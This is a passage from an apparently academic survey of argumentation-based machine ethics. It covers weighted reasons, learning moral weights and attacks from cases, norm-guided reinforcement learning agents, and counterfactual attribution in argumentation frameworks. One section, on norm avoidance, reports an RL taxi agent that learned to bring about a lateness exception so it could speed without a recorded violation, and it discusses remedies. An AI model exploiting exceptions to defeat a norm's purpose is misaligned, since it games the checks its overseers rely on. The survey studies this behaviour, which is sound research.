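Only the additive function lets attenuators reduce a reason's weight to zero. Under the other three, attenuators can weaken a reason, but only undercutting can remove it.

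To reach a verdict, the program scores each option as the total final weight of the reasons for it minus the total final weight of the reasons against it. An option is permissible if no other option scores higher, and required if it is the only permissible option. Any option that is not permissible is forbidden.

### Who gets the cake

Alcaraz and colleagues illustrate this with a family example. Your mother gave you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. You are now on a video call with her, and your hungry niece is sitting next to you. Your niece stole a toy from another child today but sincerely regrets it. When your mother sees how hungry your niece looks, she releases you from the promise. You can either eat the cake or give it to your niece.

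| Fact | Role | Default weight | Final weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You promised to eat the cake | Reason for eating | 2 | 0 |
| You would enjoy it | Reason for eating | 2 | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | Reason for giving | 3 | 3 |
| Your niece would enjoy it | Reason for giving | 2 | 2 |
| Your niece stole a toy | Reason against giving | 3 | 1 |
| She regrets stealing it | Attenuates the theft | 2 | 2 |
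| Your mother releases you | Undercuts the promise | 3 | 3 |

Eating the cake scores 0 + 2 = 2, and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so you are required to give it to your niece. The scores are the same under all four functions because the theft is the only reason with an attenuator, and its attenuated weight is 1 whether calculated as 3 − 2 or 3 / (1 + 2).

The functions can disagree once an undercutter has an attenuator. Suppose your mother released you only because your niece was making a scene, and this attenuates the release with a weight of 3. Under the additive function, the release drops to 0 and the promise regains its weight of 2. Both options then score 4, so both are permissible. Under the other functions, the release keeps a weight of 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75. An undercutter with any positive weight cancels the reason it targets, so the promise still has no weight and you must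 give the cake away. Alcaraz and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of function usually makes less difference than it does in this example.

The weights in this example are stipulated, but the proposal for real applications is to estimate them from decided cases. A single graph can cover a range of situations, since each situation includes only some of the graph's facts.

### Justifying and requiring

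In a normative graph, two options are both permissible only if their scores are exactly equal, so even a tiny extra reason for one of them makes it required. In many ordinary choices, a small extra reason does not have this effect. Tucker, in *The Weight of Reasons*, considers someone who could spend money on a nice dinner or do more good by giving it to an effective charity. Either is permissible, and the dinner would presumably remain permissible if the charity became slightly more effective.

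Tucker explains this by giving every reason two weights. Its justifying weight is how good it is at making an act permissible, and its requiring weight is how good it is at making a permissible act required. The pleasure of eating out justifies going to the restaurant but does little to require it. Tucker (2022) argues in *Weighing Reasons Against* that a single pair of scales cannot represent this, because it works only if every reason has the same proportion of justifying to requiring weight.

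Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, formalise the theory. They compare options two at a time, adding up the weights of the reasons for each:

- A is permissible relative to B if A's justifying weight is at least B's requiring weight.
- A is a commitment relative to B if A's requiring weight is greater than B's justifying weight. B is then impermissible relative to A.

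Tucker describes the overall decision as a tournament. An option is permissible only if it is permissible relative to every alternative.

Their main example is a dilemma about a child in a burning building. You can save the child and suffer severe burns (Save), keep a promise to meet a friend at a café (Café), or stand around and watch (Bystander). Yu and colleagues take the weights from Tucker's book:

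| Contest | Justifying weights | Requiring weights | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Café and Bystander | 25 and 0 | 25 and 0 | Bystander loses, because 0 < 25 |
| Café and Save | 525 and 100 | 25 and 100 | Neither loses |
| Save and Bystander | 100 and 500 | 100 and 0 | Neither loses |

Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and no requiring weight. It counts in favour of both Café and Bystander when each is compared with Save, but it is irrelevant when they are compared with each other, since neither involves burns. The promise has a justifying weight of 25 and a requiring weight of 25. Café's justifying weight is therefore 25 against Bystander and 525 against Save.

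You may therefore save the child or go to the café, but you may not stand by. If you had not promised to meet anyone, standing by would also have been permissible, because no one has to accept severe burns. A single scale gives a worse answer because it would forbid saving the child. Avoiding the burns would then have a requiring weight of 500 as well, which exceeds the 100 that justifies the rescue.

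### Options as arguments

Yu and colleagues then treat each option as an argument, where A attacks B if B loses the contest between them. In the burning building case, the only attack is from Café to Bystander. Yu and colleagues prove that the permissible options are exactly the unattacked arguments, whatever the weights.

Tucker's theory differs from Dung's approach because it has no notion of defence. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and neither A nor C beats the other. Under the grounded semantics, A defends C, so both are accepted. In Tucker's theory, C is impermissible because B is a better option, even though B is also wrong. It makes sense to reinstate an argument when the objection to it has been answered, but an option doesn't become acceptable just because the option that beat it was itself beaten.

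The two approaches agree if the contests meet certain conditions. Reason independence means that each reason belongs to an option and appears in every contest involving that option. Weight independence means that it has the same two weights in all of them. Yu and colleagues also assume that all the reasons are of one type, defined by whether they justify more than they require. Given these assumptions, they prove that:

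- The grounded extension contains exactly the permissible options.
- If all reasons justify more than they require, or all justify and require equally, at least one option is permissible. There is only one complete extension, which is also preferred and stable.
- If all reasons require more than they justify, every two options conflict. Each preferred extension contains a single option and is stable, but there may be no permissible option.

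The second result follows from a chain of inequalities. If A beats B and B beats C, then A's requiring weight exceeds B's justifying weight, which is at least as great as B's requiring weight, which exceeds C's justifying weight. So A also beats C, and A's defeat of B cannot reinstate C.

The independence assumptions also save work, because each option needs only one pair of totals instead of a new pair for every contest. But the burning building case violates them, since Café's justifying weight changes between contests. The case also mixes types of reason. The grounded extension happens to give the right answer here, because the framework contains only one attack, but the theorems don't guarantee this for other cases with reasons like avoiding the burns.

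A machine still has to choose when several options are permissible. Yu and colleagues add attacks in both directions between such options, then keep an attack only if its source is at least as strongly permitted as its target. The strength of an option's permission, relative to another option, is the amount by which its justifying weight exceeds the other's requiring weight.

They illustrate this with a judge deciding who should have custody of a child, using made-up weights. The child's stronger bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3. The better schools near the mother have weights of 6 and 2. Each side's justifying weight is at least as large as the other's requiring weight (7 ≥ 2 and 6 ≥ 3), so both decisions are permissible. The father's margin is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so the father gets custody. If one parent also asks for shared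 custody, a new ground, cooperation between the parents, supports it with a justifying weight of only 1. Shared custody is impermissible because this is less than the requiring weight on either side.

This tie-breaking rule is much less convincing in the burning building case. Café's margin over Save is 525 − 100 = 425, while Save's margin over Café is 100 − 25 = 75, so under the rule the agent would go to the café and leave the child in the fire. An option can be strongly permitted without being morally better, and a rule for rescuers needs some measure of which option is morally better.

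### Putting weights on facts

Tucker's weights apply to moral reasons, so someone has to decide how much each reason matters. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* by putting weights only on the facts of a case. They extend assumption-based argumentation and treat ethical principles as the assumptions.

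In one example, a care robot brings medicine to a patient who refuses it. The two assumptions are that the robot should respect autonomy and that it should act beneficently. If going without the medicine is risky, beneficence supports giving it, which contradicts respect for autonomy because the patient has refused. Autonomy supports withholding it, but that contradicts beneficence if she is at risk. Without weights, there are two stable extensions, one for each principle. If the patient had not refused, the robot could have satisfied both principles by giving her the medicine.

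The weights measure how strongly each fact holds. The patient's refusal has a weight of 0.9, and the risk of physical harm has a weight of 0.7, which a separate program could estimate from her condition. In the default version, a derivation has the weight of its weakest fact, and an attack has the weight of the derivation behind it. The user sets an "inconsistency budget", which is the weight of the heaviest attack the program may ignore.

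With a budget of 0, the same two extensions remain. With a budget of 0.7, the program can ignore both attacks and accept both principles. This third extension supports both giving and withholding the medicine, so the robot cannot act on it, but the budget of 0.7 it requires shows how badly the principles conflict. Across all the extensions, the argument for giving the medicine has a weight of 0.7 and the argument for withholding it has a weight of 0.9. Baldi and colleagues interpret this as a slight recommendation not to give it, which a human operator can override. They want the system to help people untangle ethical conflicts rather than settle them on its own.

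It's doubtful that this avoids weighting the principles. Comparing 0.7 with 0.9 puts risk and reluctance on the same scale, and so gives beneficence and autonomy equal importance. Oddly, the patient's reduced mental capacity, rated 0.8, helps to determine her risk but does not weaken her refusal. In a normative graph, it could attenuate the refusal. Under the multiplicative function, the refusal would fall to 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5, and the recommendation would be to give her the medicine.

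The default version also does not add reasons up, so a second, independent danger of 0.7 would leave the case for the medicine at 0.7. The general definition allows other ways of combining weights, and Baldi and colleagues say they are adding some to the software.

### Do reasons really add up?

Alcaraz and colleagues use the sum because it is the simplest way to combine reasons, but say their model could use other functions. Sums go wrong most obviously when reasons overlap. If your niece would enjoy the cake mainly because she is hungry, the graph counts her hunger twice, and counting it once could turn the verdict into a tie. In *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons*, Leitgeb adds up the strengths of reasons for belief only when those reasons do not overlap.

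Reasons can also weaken each other. In Horty's example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but rain makes the heat less unpleasant, so together they may be a weaker reason than either alone. A normative graph can represent some of this by making the rain attenuate the heat.

Keeling (2021) raises a more general objection in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, arguing that no additive model can represent both cases where either of two reasons is enough to justify an act and cases where both are necessary. For example, suppose you promised your grandmother to give money to homeless people if you could afford it, and giving it to the person in front of you would also be kind. Either reason is enough to justify giving. Both reasons are necessary when a witness is asked to confirm that she saw the defendant plotting against the state. She should do so only if the statement is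 true and confirming it is just, and it may be unjust if the state is illegitimate.

In his version of the model, a factor counts as 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two factors. The act is justified if the weighted sum is greater than 0 (a strict threshold) or at least 0 (a weak threshold).

- If either factor is enough, a strict threshold requires w₁ − w₂ > 0 and w₂ − w₁ > 0. These cannot both be true, so the threshold must be weak.
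- If both factors are necessary, a weak threshold requires w₁ − w₂ < 0 and w₂ − w₁ < 0. These cannot both be true either, so the threshold must be strict.

Normative graphs count an absent reason as 0, not −1, but this only determines which kind of case they can handle. With a strict threshold, where the weights must sum to more than 0, they can represent a case where either of two reasons is enough, but not one where both are needed. If neither reason is enough alone, neither weight is positive, so their sum can't be positive.

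A designer's most practical reply is that other reasons are usually present. In the care robot case at the start of this section, neither the missed dose nor the unsteadiness outweighs the patient's privacy, but together they do. Keeling accepts that his proof does not cover cases where the background reasons favour one side. He objects to adding a constant to the sum to get the same effect in every case, because the constant would not match anything people notice when they deliberate. It would also have to be negative when both reasons are necessary and positive when one is enough. This objection is weaker when the designer can name the background reason, such as privacy in the robot's case.

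Another reply is that only ultimate reasons add up, and that the examples involve reasons that depend on deeper ones. Keeling answers with honesty and justice, which philosophers often consider ultimate. The witness needs both reasons. But suppose an examiner has accidentally swapped your low mark with your friend's high one and refuses to correct it. Either reason alone is then enough to justify telling your friend. Philosophers have not agreed on a list of ultimate reasons, so Keeling does not claim that these examples are decisive.

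They do make it harder to vary the threshold from case to case. Justifying a strict threshold on the grounds that both reasons are necessary would be circular, because the threshold is supposed to explain why both are necessary. Ranking honesty against justice doesn't help either, because the same two reasons appear in both cases. Making the weights imprecise doesn't solve the problem. If the act is justified when at least one precise version of the weights favours it, the model can handle only the cases where one reason is enough. If every version must favour it, the model can handle only the cases where both are necessary.

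A more promising reply is to let context change the weights before adding them. In Keeling's model, the weight of each reason is independent of the other reasons present, whereas in normative graphs it can depend on them. For example, the designer can make injustice undercut the witness's reason to be honest, so that honesty supports confirming the plot only when doing so is just. A review of the book *Weighing Reasons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* attributes a related idea to Ralf Bader, who separates modifiers from the reasons they affect and allows reasons to be additive locally.

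A designer who can add undercutters freely can get almost any verdict, and the sum then explains very little. Moral particularists would go further. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes them as holding that nobody can state in finite terms when a feature of a situation gives rise to a reason. If they are right, no finite graph can capture all of morality, although one might still be accurate enough for a robot with a narrow job.

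Keeling's proof gives each reason only one weight, so Tucker's two weights offer another way to avoid its conclusion. Suppose again that an absent factor counts against the act as much as it would count for it if present. When one factor is present and the other is absent, the act is permissible if the present factor's justifying weight is at least the absent factor's requiring weight. One factor is therefore enough if both weights are 1 for each factor, but both factors are necessary if each has a justifying weight of 1 and a requiring weight of 2.

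This solution has two problems. First, honesty and justice would need different proportions of the two weights in the courtroom and in the exam case, so the weights would again depend on context. Second, when both factors are necessary but only one is present, refraining from the act fails the same test, 1 against 2. A witness whose evidence would be true but unjust would then be permitted neither to confirm the plot nor to deny it.

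## Learning the rules and weights from cases

Whoever wrote the examples about the cake, the burning building and the custody dispute also chose the weights. The designer of a working machine needs a source for the arguments, the attacks between them and the weights, which is known as the acquisition problem. Decided cases are an obvious source, because people often agree more easily that a particular act was wrong than on how much a promise weighs.

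However, ethicists can reach the same verdict for different reasons. They might decide that the care robot should alert the nurse because the patient's life is in danger, because of the form she signed, or because they give privacy little weight. Someone therefore has to give the program part of the moral theory in advance, or tell it why each verdict is right.

### Estimating weights with a genetic algorithm

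Alcaraz and colleagues assume that someone, such as a professional ethicist, has already drawn the normative graph. The program has this graph and a set of cases with known verdicts, and lacks only the default weights.

They estimate these weights with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions through selection, recombination and random change. Each candidate is a list with one weight between 0 and 5 for every consideration in the graph. The algorithm starts with ten candidates, in which every weight is 2.5, and runs for up to 100 generations:

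1. Score each candidate by the number of training cases in which its weights give exactly the right set of permissible options.
2. Keep the best candidates and replace 40% of the population with children. To make two children, cut two parents' lists at the same point and swap the ends.
3. In each child, replace one randomly chosen weight with a random number between 0 and 5.

This method suits the problem because slightly changing one weight usually changes no verdict, so the score gives little indication of which direction to move in. Large random changes also help the search escape solutions that are only locally best.

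To test the algorithm, Alcaraz and colleagues generated random graphs, drew 500 cases from each graph and computed the verdicts. They hid the weights, trained the algorithm on 200 cases and had it predict the verdicts in the other 300. With the additive function, it predicted about 90% correctly when the graph contained 50 considerations and more than 80% when it contained 100.

They also tried corrupting the training data, by giving each case a 40% chance of having its verdict replaced with a random one. In a further test they skipped the learning and gave every consideration a weight of 2.5. The learned results in this table are for graphs with 50 considerations:

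| Function | Constant weights | Learned weights | Learned from 40% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 62.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| Multiplicative | 69.1% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| First mixed | 72.6% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Second mixed | 72.5% | 94.6% | 94.2% |

Constant weights do well because the graph already contains a lot of moral information. Even if every reason weighs the same, undercutters still cancel the right reasons, and an option with many reasons in its favour tends to win. Alcaraz and colleagues say that good weights account for only 30 to 40 percentage points of the accuracy, but the differences in their figures are 22 to 28 points.

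They suggest that the additive function may be a poor choice for learning. The evidence for this is weak, since the additive function scored between 94.5% and 95.4% on cases generated with the other three functions, about as well as those functions did.

The noise result is less impressive than it looks, because random errors barely affect which candidate scores highest. Five options can form 31 non-empty sets, so a random set rarely matches any candidate's prediction, and random errors lower every candidate's score by about the same amount. But people's moral errors are unlikely to be random. If everyone who decides the cases underrates the interests of strangers, the algorithm will learn a low weight for those interests, and measuring its accuracy against their decisions will not reveal the error.

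High accuracy also doesn't show that the learned weights are correct. Under the additive function, doubling every weight changes no verdict, and many less uniform changes will also leave the verdicts on a given set of cases unchanged. Two graphs could give the same verdicts on all 500 cases while assigning different importance to a promise.

More importantly, these experiments used no real moral data. The verdicts came from the same model that the algorithm was fitting, and the algorithm was given the correct graph. The results show that it can recover verdicts if morality works like a normative graph and an expert has drawn that graph correctly. Alcaraz and colleagues say that the framework is not ready for real applications.

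### Learning which arguments attack which

If verdicts depend so heavily on which arguments attack which, it would help to learn the attacks as well as the weights. Alcaraz attempts this in his doctoral dissertation, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, with an algorithm called ARIA. ARIA uses no weights. It searches for a set of attacks that reproduces the decisions in a data set.

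Each case in the data lists attributes and records whether someone made a particular decision. ARIA turns every possible value of an attribute, such as "the pedestrians were crossing legally", into an argument. It adds a target argument, which stands for the decision, and a special argument that can attack only the target. An argument that attacks the special argument defends the target, so it counts in favour of the decision. To predict the decision in a new case, ARIA keeps the arguments that are true of the case, computes the grounded extension, and predicts the decision if the target is in the extension.

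The search begins with the target alone and changes one attack at a time. Graphs with fewer errors on the training cases rank higher, and ties go to the graph with fewer attacks. One variant adds arguments that apply when a fact is absent, and another adds a relation of support between arguments.

On six standard classification problems, such as diagnosing heart disease and identifying irises, ARIA's accuracy averaged 91.5%. A support vector machine, a widely used statistical classifier, averaged 89.5%. Its average was lower only because it did very badly on heart disease (57.8%, against 79.3% for ARIA). On the other five problems, it averaged 95.9% and ARIA averaged 93.9%. ARIA therefore seems to trade a little accuracy for a graph that people can read.

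Alcaraz also applied ARIA to 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare. Its graph predicted 98.4% of the test cases correctly. People often disagree about these dilemmas, so such high accuracy suggests that the 200 decisions were unusually consistent.

In one case, the car could spare two people who were crossing legally or five who were crossing illegally. The graph supports sparing the two, and the program extracts the explanation that they were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same either way. Someone who thinks that three extra lives matter more than a traffic offence can see where to object. The data record only whether one outcome harms more, fewer or equally many people, so the graph would give the same answer if the car could spare fifty people instead of five.

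### Correcting a robot's reasons

Both methods learn from verdicts alone. A teacher can give much more information by also naming the reason the machine overlooked. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, uses this kind of feedback. It develops the delivery robot described earlier, which has to cross a narrow bridge and may encounter someone drowning.

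The robot uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Its reward is for delivering parcels. Its moral knowledge is separate, in a "reason theory" made up of Horty's default rules and the priorities between them. The theory grows through correction:

1. A person falls into the water. The robot has no rule about this, so it carries on with its delivery.
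2. A moral judge, meaning a person or group with the authority to correct the robot, tells it that it had a reason to rescue the person.
3. The robot adds a default rule that leads from "someone is in the water" to a duty to rescue them.
4. If this duty later conflicts with the duty not to push people off the bridge, further feedback teaches the robot which has priority.

The duties that the robot derives then constrain its actions in a way that depends on the kind of duty. Dargasz proposes enforcing prohibitions with a shield, which removes forbidden actions before the robot chooses among the rest. Removing actions doesn't ensure that the robot rescues someone from the water, so for a rescue it interrupts its delivery and follows a policy trained specifically for rescuing people. Because the duties are not part of the delivery reward, no number of parcels can outweigh them.

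Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, including some with chance events and one with a larger map. She reports that it learned to reason correctly from the feedback and acted on the duties it derived. She also compared it with a popular alternative that builds moral value into the rewards, and she considers the results promising for her approach.

In these tests, however, the moral judge was a rule-based program, so the robot was recovering rules someone had already written, much as the genetic algorithm was recovering verdicts from an existing graph. Human judges would contradict each other and sometimes themselves, and a robot that adds a rule after each correction needs a way to handle those contradictions.

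The design also makes the robot's moral reasoning only as good as its judge's. In one of Dargasz's examples, the robot learns to rank rescuing above not pushing, and pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. She thinks this reasoning is arguably sound. Ross, who held that the duty not to harm is more stringent than the duty to help, would presumably have taught the robot to rank not pushing above rescuing. Dargasz also discusses the objection that the reason theory neglects consequences and their probabilities. A fixed priority for rescue applies no matter how likely the rescue is to succeed.

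### From judging agents to the Pinocchio pipeline

Before his dissertation, Alcaraz and others developed AJAR ("A Judging Agents-based RL-framework"), which kept moral judgement in the reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes AJAR as the base of the later design. AJAR has one judging agent for each moral value, such as environmental sustainability. Each judge has some arguments for the learning agent's latest action, some against it, and some that only defeat other arguments.

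After each action, the judge keeps the arguments that are true of the new situation and computes the grounded extension. One formula for its score divides the number of accepted arguments for the action by the total number of accepted arguments for or against it. If the judge accepts two arguments for the action and one against, the score is 2/3, and if it accepts none of either kind, the score is 1/2. AJAR then combines the scores of all the judges with the reward for the task.

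When everything is combined into one number, a large enough reward for the task can make up for a poor moral score. Alcaraz considers this trade-off acceptable for ethical values, which often involve compromise, but not for norms that an agent must follow. He also criticises AJAR for combining the scores in a largely arbitrary way and for letting each judge consider its value in isolation.

His new architecture, π-NoCCHIO, addresses these problems by combining ideas from two other systems. Several stakeholders contribute arguments, as in Jiminy, and the agent learns about violations separately from rewards, as in a norm-guided agent developed by Neufeld.

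The system uses argumentation to decide whether a norm applies. Suppose an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road next to a nearly empty car park. One norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's model contributes the argument that taxis are an exception, which attacks the norm. The police model adds the argument that there is a parking space nearby, which attacks the exception. The grounded extension therefore contains the norm, and the system records a violation because the taxi has stopped.

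The system uses a ranking of the stakeholders to try to break ties between arguments. If the norm is still undecided, the system records no violation, which leaves the agent free to act. This default is reasonable for parking but less so for norms that protect people from serious harm.

The agent learns two numbers for each action it could take in each situation, the total reward it can expect and the violations it can expect. It first discards every action that doesn't minimise expected violations, and then chooses the action with the highest expected reward from those that remain. In Alcaraz's example, a customer is waiting nearby, the speed limit is 50 km/h and the taxi can park legally:

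| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. Under AJAR's approach, it might have stopped on the road, depending on how heavily the combined score penalised the violation. Alcaraz also offers a more flexible version that keeps any action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the best.

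He tested both versions on a simulated 10 × 10 grid with three norms, against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. In the basic environment, the taxi learned to avoid violations and earned a reward of 77, close to the violation-free maximum of 79. In another environment, a simulated human operator sometimes insisted on the speed limit even when there was an exception, and the taxi learned to comply. In a third, the taxi could take a shortcut over a short stretch of pavement. The strict version stayed off the pavement, while the flexible version took the shortcut, committing one violation.

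Alcaraz wrote the norms, arguments and attacks for these tests by hand. In the full pipeline, a user would find the norms with an existing data-mining technique, ARIA would learn their exceptions, and π-NoCCHIO would train the agent. But he evaluated the components separately, so the taxi never learned from a graph that ARIA had produced. Connecting them could cause a new problem, because ARIA learns exceptions from what people do, and from the behaviour of taxi drivers it might well learn that being late is an exception to the norm against speeding.

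After training, the agent no longer needs the stakeholders' models, and Alcaraz suggests removing them to protect private information. The deployed taxi then acts on learned numbers and contains no arguments. After an accident, investigators could reconnect the models to work out which norms applied. The models can show why an action counted as a violation, but not directly why the taxi chose it, since that also depends on how well the taxi had learned to predict rewards and violations.

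### Agents that bring about their own exceptions

The taxi tests also revealed a problem specific to defeasible norms. In one environment, the taxi lost nothing by waiting before it had picked up a passenger. The taxi company's model treated a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening as late, and lateness was an exception to the speed limit. The taxi learned to wait until evening, when it could drive fast without committing a violation.

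Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, in which an agent follows the letter of a norm but exploits an exception to defeat its purpose. His human example is people who reportedly adopted dogs during Covid-19 lockdowns to be allowed outside. In another example, a version of Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but may eat an adjacent orange ghost in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has an incentive to seek out orange ghosts.

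This incentive arises when a system rewards the agent for a task and also lets it influence which arguments are true. An agent that only applies its arguments has no such incentive. Better arguments can help, but designers are unlikely to foresee every loophole, for the same reason they can't list every exception.

One of Alcaraz's remedies changes how the agent ranks its actions. He counts an agent as responsible for defeating a norm if it chose an action that made the defeat more likely than some alternative would have. The agent still minimises violations first. Among the remaining actions, it minimises failures to comply with norms it was responsible for defeating, and only then maximises reward. Under this ranking, waiting for evening in order to drive fast would come below driving slowly.

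This remedy can't distinguish a person who adopts a dog to get around the lockdown from one who simply wants a dog, since both are responsible for the exception. Alcaraz's definition of norm avoidance makes this distinction by excusing an agent that had to defeat the norm to reach another legitimate goal. However, someone has to label the agent's goals in advance to apply this excuse, which adds to the information people have to supply by hand.

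### Getting arguments out of text

Moral arguments mostly exist as text, in laws, codes of conduct and case discussions, so another approach is to extract them with a program. Extraction errors could matter a great deal. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* reviews techniques for finding norms, including Norms Miner, which extracts them from bug reports in open-source software projects. Its recall was 0.74 and its precision 0.73, so it missed about a quarter of the norms, and about a quarter of what it extracted was not a norm.

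A rough calculation shows how this could affect a verdict. Suppose a tool with the same recall, 0.74, had to find the care robot's four arguments, and that it missed each one independently, added no false arguments and got all the attacks right. The robot alerts the nurse if the tool finds V (report missed doses) and either misses P (the privacy request) or finds at least one of R (the danger to her life) and F (the signed form). The probability of this is 0.74 × (1 − 0.74 × 0.26²), or about 70%. The privacy part of the reasoning is fairly robust because either R or F is enough to answer P. Most of the errors come from missing V, because no other argument supports alerting the nurse in its place.

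Large language models can find arguments and also produce them in a structured form. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents CHAL, a system in which several language models debate questions with no agreed answer. Each model writes out its position as a thesis supported by claims, which rest on evidence, assumptions and definitions. It gives each supporting element a strength between 0 and 1.

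Ordinary code then enforces some consistency. No claim can be stronger than the weakest element it depends on, which resembles the weakest-link principle. If a critic weakens a piece of evidence, the reduction carries through to every claim built on it. The models also attack each other's positions, and another language model adjudicates. CHAL differs in this from Dung's approach, where a formal semantics judges the arguments.

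By default, the strength of the thesis is the average strength of its n claims multiplied by n / (n + 1). The multiplier rewards a broad case, but it can reward padding too. A single claim of strength 0.9 gives a thesis strength of 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. Adding a mediocre claim of strength 0.5 lowers the average to 0.7 but raises the thesis strength to 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.47. Opposing models may attack the weaker claim, but the formula still favors including it.

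The strengths start as the models' own estimates. Giovannelli and Kent acknowledge evidence that language models tend to grow more confident during a debate, whether or not this is warranted, and they rely on cross-examination to lower inflated values.

The user can choose among six ethical systems and eight systems of logic for the adjudicator, and set how much each counts. In the experiments, the adjudicator's values determined the overall direction in which the debaters' beliefs moved. This makes the influence of those values easy to study. A language model can supply the arguments and estimate their strengths, but the outcome still depends heavily on an ethical system that someone chose beforehand.

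## Finding the responsible arguments by removing them

Whether people or programs supply the arguments, anyone affected by a verdict may want to know which of them it depends on. The most direct way to find out is to remove an argument and see whether the verdict changes. Removal-based attribution does this in three steps:

1. Delete an argument, along with every attack it makes or receives.
2. Recompute the labels under the semantics that produced the verdict.
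3. Compare the new label of the topic argument, meaning the argument whose acceptance someone wants explained, with its original label.

If the topic argument's label changes, the procedure attributes the verdict to the deleted argument. "Removal-based" is just a description of this procedure, and no published semantics seems to have that name. Step 2 can use any of Dung's semantics.

The procedure is a version of the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would have been different without it. Courts use it when they ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness.

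### Deleting arguments, attacks and premises

A program can also change a framework without deleting a whole argument:

- Deleting an attack keeps both arguments but stops one from affecting the other.
- Forcing a label makes an argument in or out whatever its attackers' labels are. Sakama (2014), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Argumentation Frameworks*, wanted to answer questions such as what would follow if an accepted argument were rejected. Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, describe his two operations. To make an accepted argument out, the program adds a new, unattacked argument that attacks it. To make a rejected argument in, the program deletes every attack on it.
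- Deleting a premise removes every argument built on it.

These changes give different results for the care robot. In its final framework, R (the danger to the patient's life) and F (the signed form) each attack P (her request for privacy), and P attacks the topic argument, V (report the missed dose). R, F and V are in, and P is out.

| Change | Resulting labels | Does the robot alert the nurse? |
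| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete R | F and V in, P out | Yes |
| Delete F | R and V in, P out | Yes |
| Delete P | R, F and V in | Yes |
| Delete R and F | P in, V out | No |
| Delete R, F and P | V in | Yes |
| Delete the attack from P on V | R, F and V in, P out | Yes |
| Force R out by adding an attacker | F and V in, R and P out | Yes |
| Force P in by deleting both attacks on it | R, F and P in, V out | No |
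| Delete the premise that she missed a dose | F in, P out, no V or R | No |

Deleting R, F or P alone leaves V accepted, so testing arguments one at a time gives none of them credit. The test misses R and F because each is enough to defeat P without the other, which is called overdetermination. If both are deleted, P is accepted and V is rejected.

P fails the test for a different reason. Deleting an argument affects the others in the same way as forcing it out, because an attacker that is out has no effect on its target. P is already out, and under the grounded semantics, deleting a rejected argument never changes any other argument's label. Single deletions therefore can't show that a verdict depends on a rejection. Forcing P in does show this, because V is then out. The two tests give different results for P, but both are correct, because the alert doesn't require P to be in the framework,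 only that P be out if it is there.

Forcing labels can produce combinations that the original framework rules out. For example, forcing P to be labelled "in" leaves R, F and P all accepted, even though R and F attack P in the original framework. The result shows how the labels depend on one another, rather than a decision the robot might have reached.

Even if deleting a set of arguments doesn't change the verdict, deleting only some of them might, so a program can't rule out the smaller subsets. For example, deleting R and F stops the alert, but deleting P as well brings it back.

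Deleting a premise can reveal that arguments that look independent all rely on it. Suppose the robot learned from the patient's electronic record both that this medicine is vital and that she had signed the form. R and F then share the premise that the robot opened the right record. Neither argument passes the but-for test, but this premise does, because without it nothing counters P. *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (Borg and Bex, 2024) gives an abstract example of the same kind. One defence of the topic uses the premises r and s, and another uses r and t, so r is necessary even though neither defence is.

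In structured argumentation, deleting a premise also makes more sense than deleting an argument. If a program deletes R but keeps R's premises and rules, the method for constructing arguments will produce R again. Deleting a premise corresponds to a situation that could have occurred, such as the robot never having read the record.

### Removing an attack can't harm its target

It would be strange if V did worse after losing an attack on it. Amgoud and Vesic (2020), in *Dung's semantics satisfy attack removal monotonicity*, prove that this can't happen under the grounded, complete, preferred or stable semantics. Deleting one or more attacks on an argument never worsens that argument's status. From best to worst, the possible statuses are:

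1. It is in every extension.
2. It is in some extensions but not others.
3. It is in no extension, but no extension attacks it.
4. It is in no extension, and at least one extension attacks it.

The proof uses two facts about labellings. If an argument is labelled in, all its attackers are labelled out, so deleting some of their attacks leaves the labelling valid. If an argument is still out after the deletion, one of its remaining attackers is in, so the same labelling was valid before the deletion. The theorem also holds when the stable semantics yields no extension, whether one then counts every argument as accepted or as rejected.

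The theorem covers only attacks on the argument whose status is in question. Deleting both attacks on P improves P's status, so V goes from in to out.

The theorem also doesn't cover deleting an attacker entirely, because that attacker may have been keeping another of the topic's attackers from being accepted. Suppose R and F are absent. A location log suggests that the patient has gone to hospital, which would count against both alerting the care home's nurse and applying a privacy request that covers only the home. A motion sensor suggests that she is still in her room, so the log and the sensor attack each other. Under the grounded semantics, the log, the sensor, P and V are all undecided. Deleting the log puts the sensor in, which puts P in and V out, so V's status is worse even though it has lost an attacker. Deleting only the log's attack on V leaves V undecided.

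### When a backup hides the argument in use

In pre-emption, one argument does the work while a backup stands ready to replace it. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with six abstract arguments. The attacks below are theirs, but the content is invented:

- Alert: the patient missed a dose, so alert the nurse. This is the topic argument.
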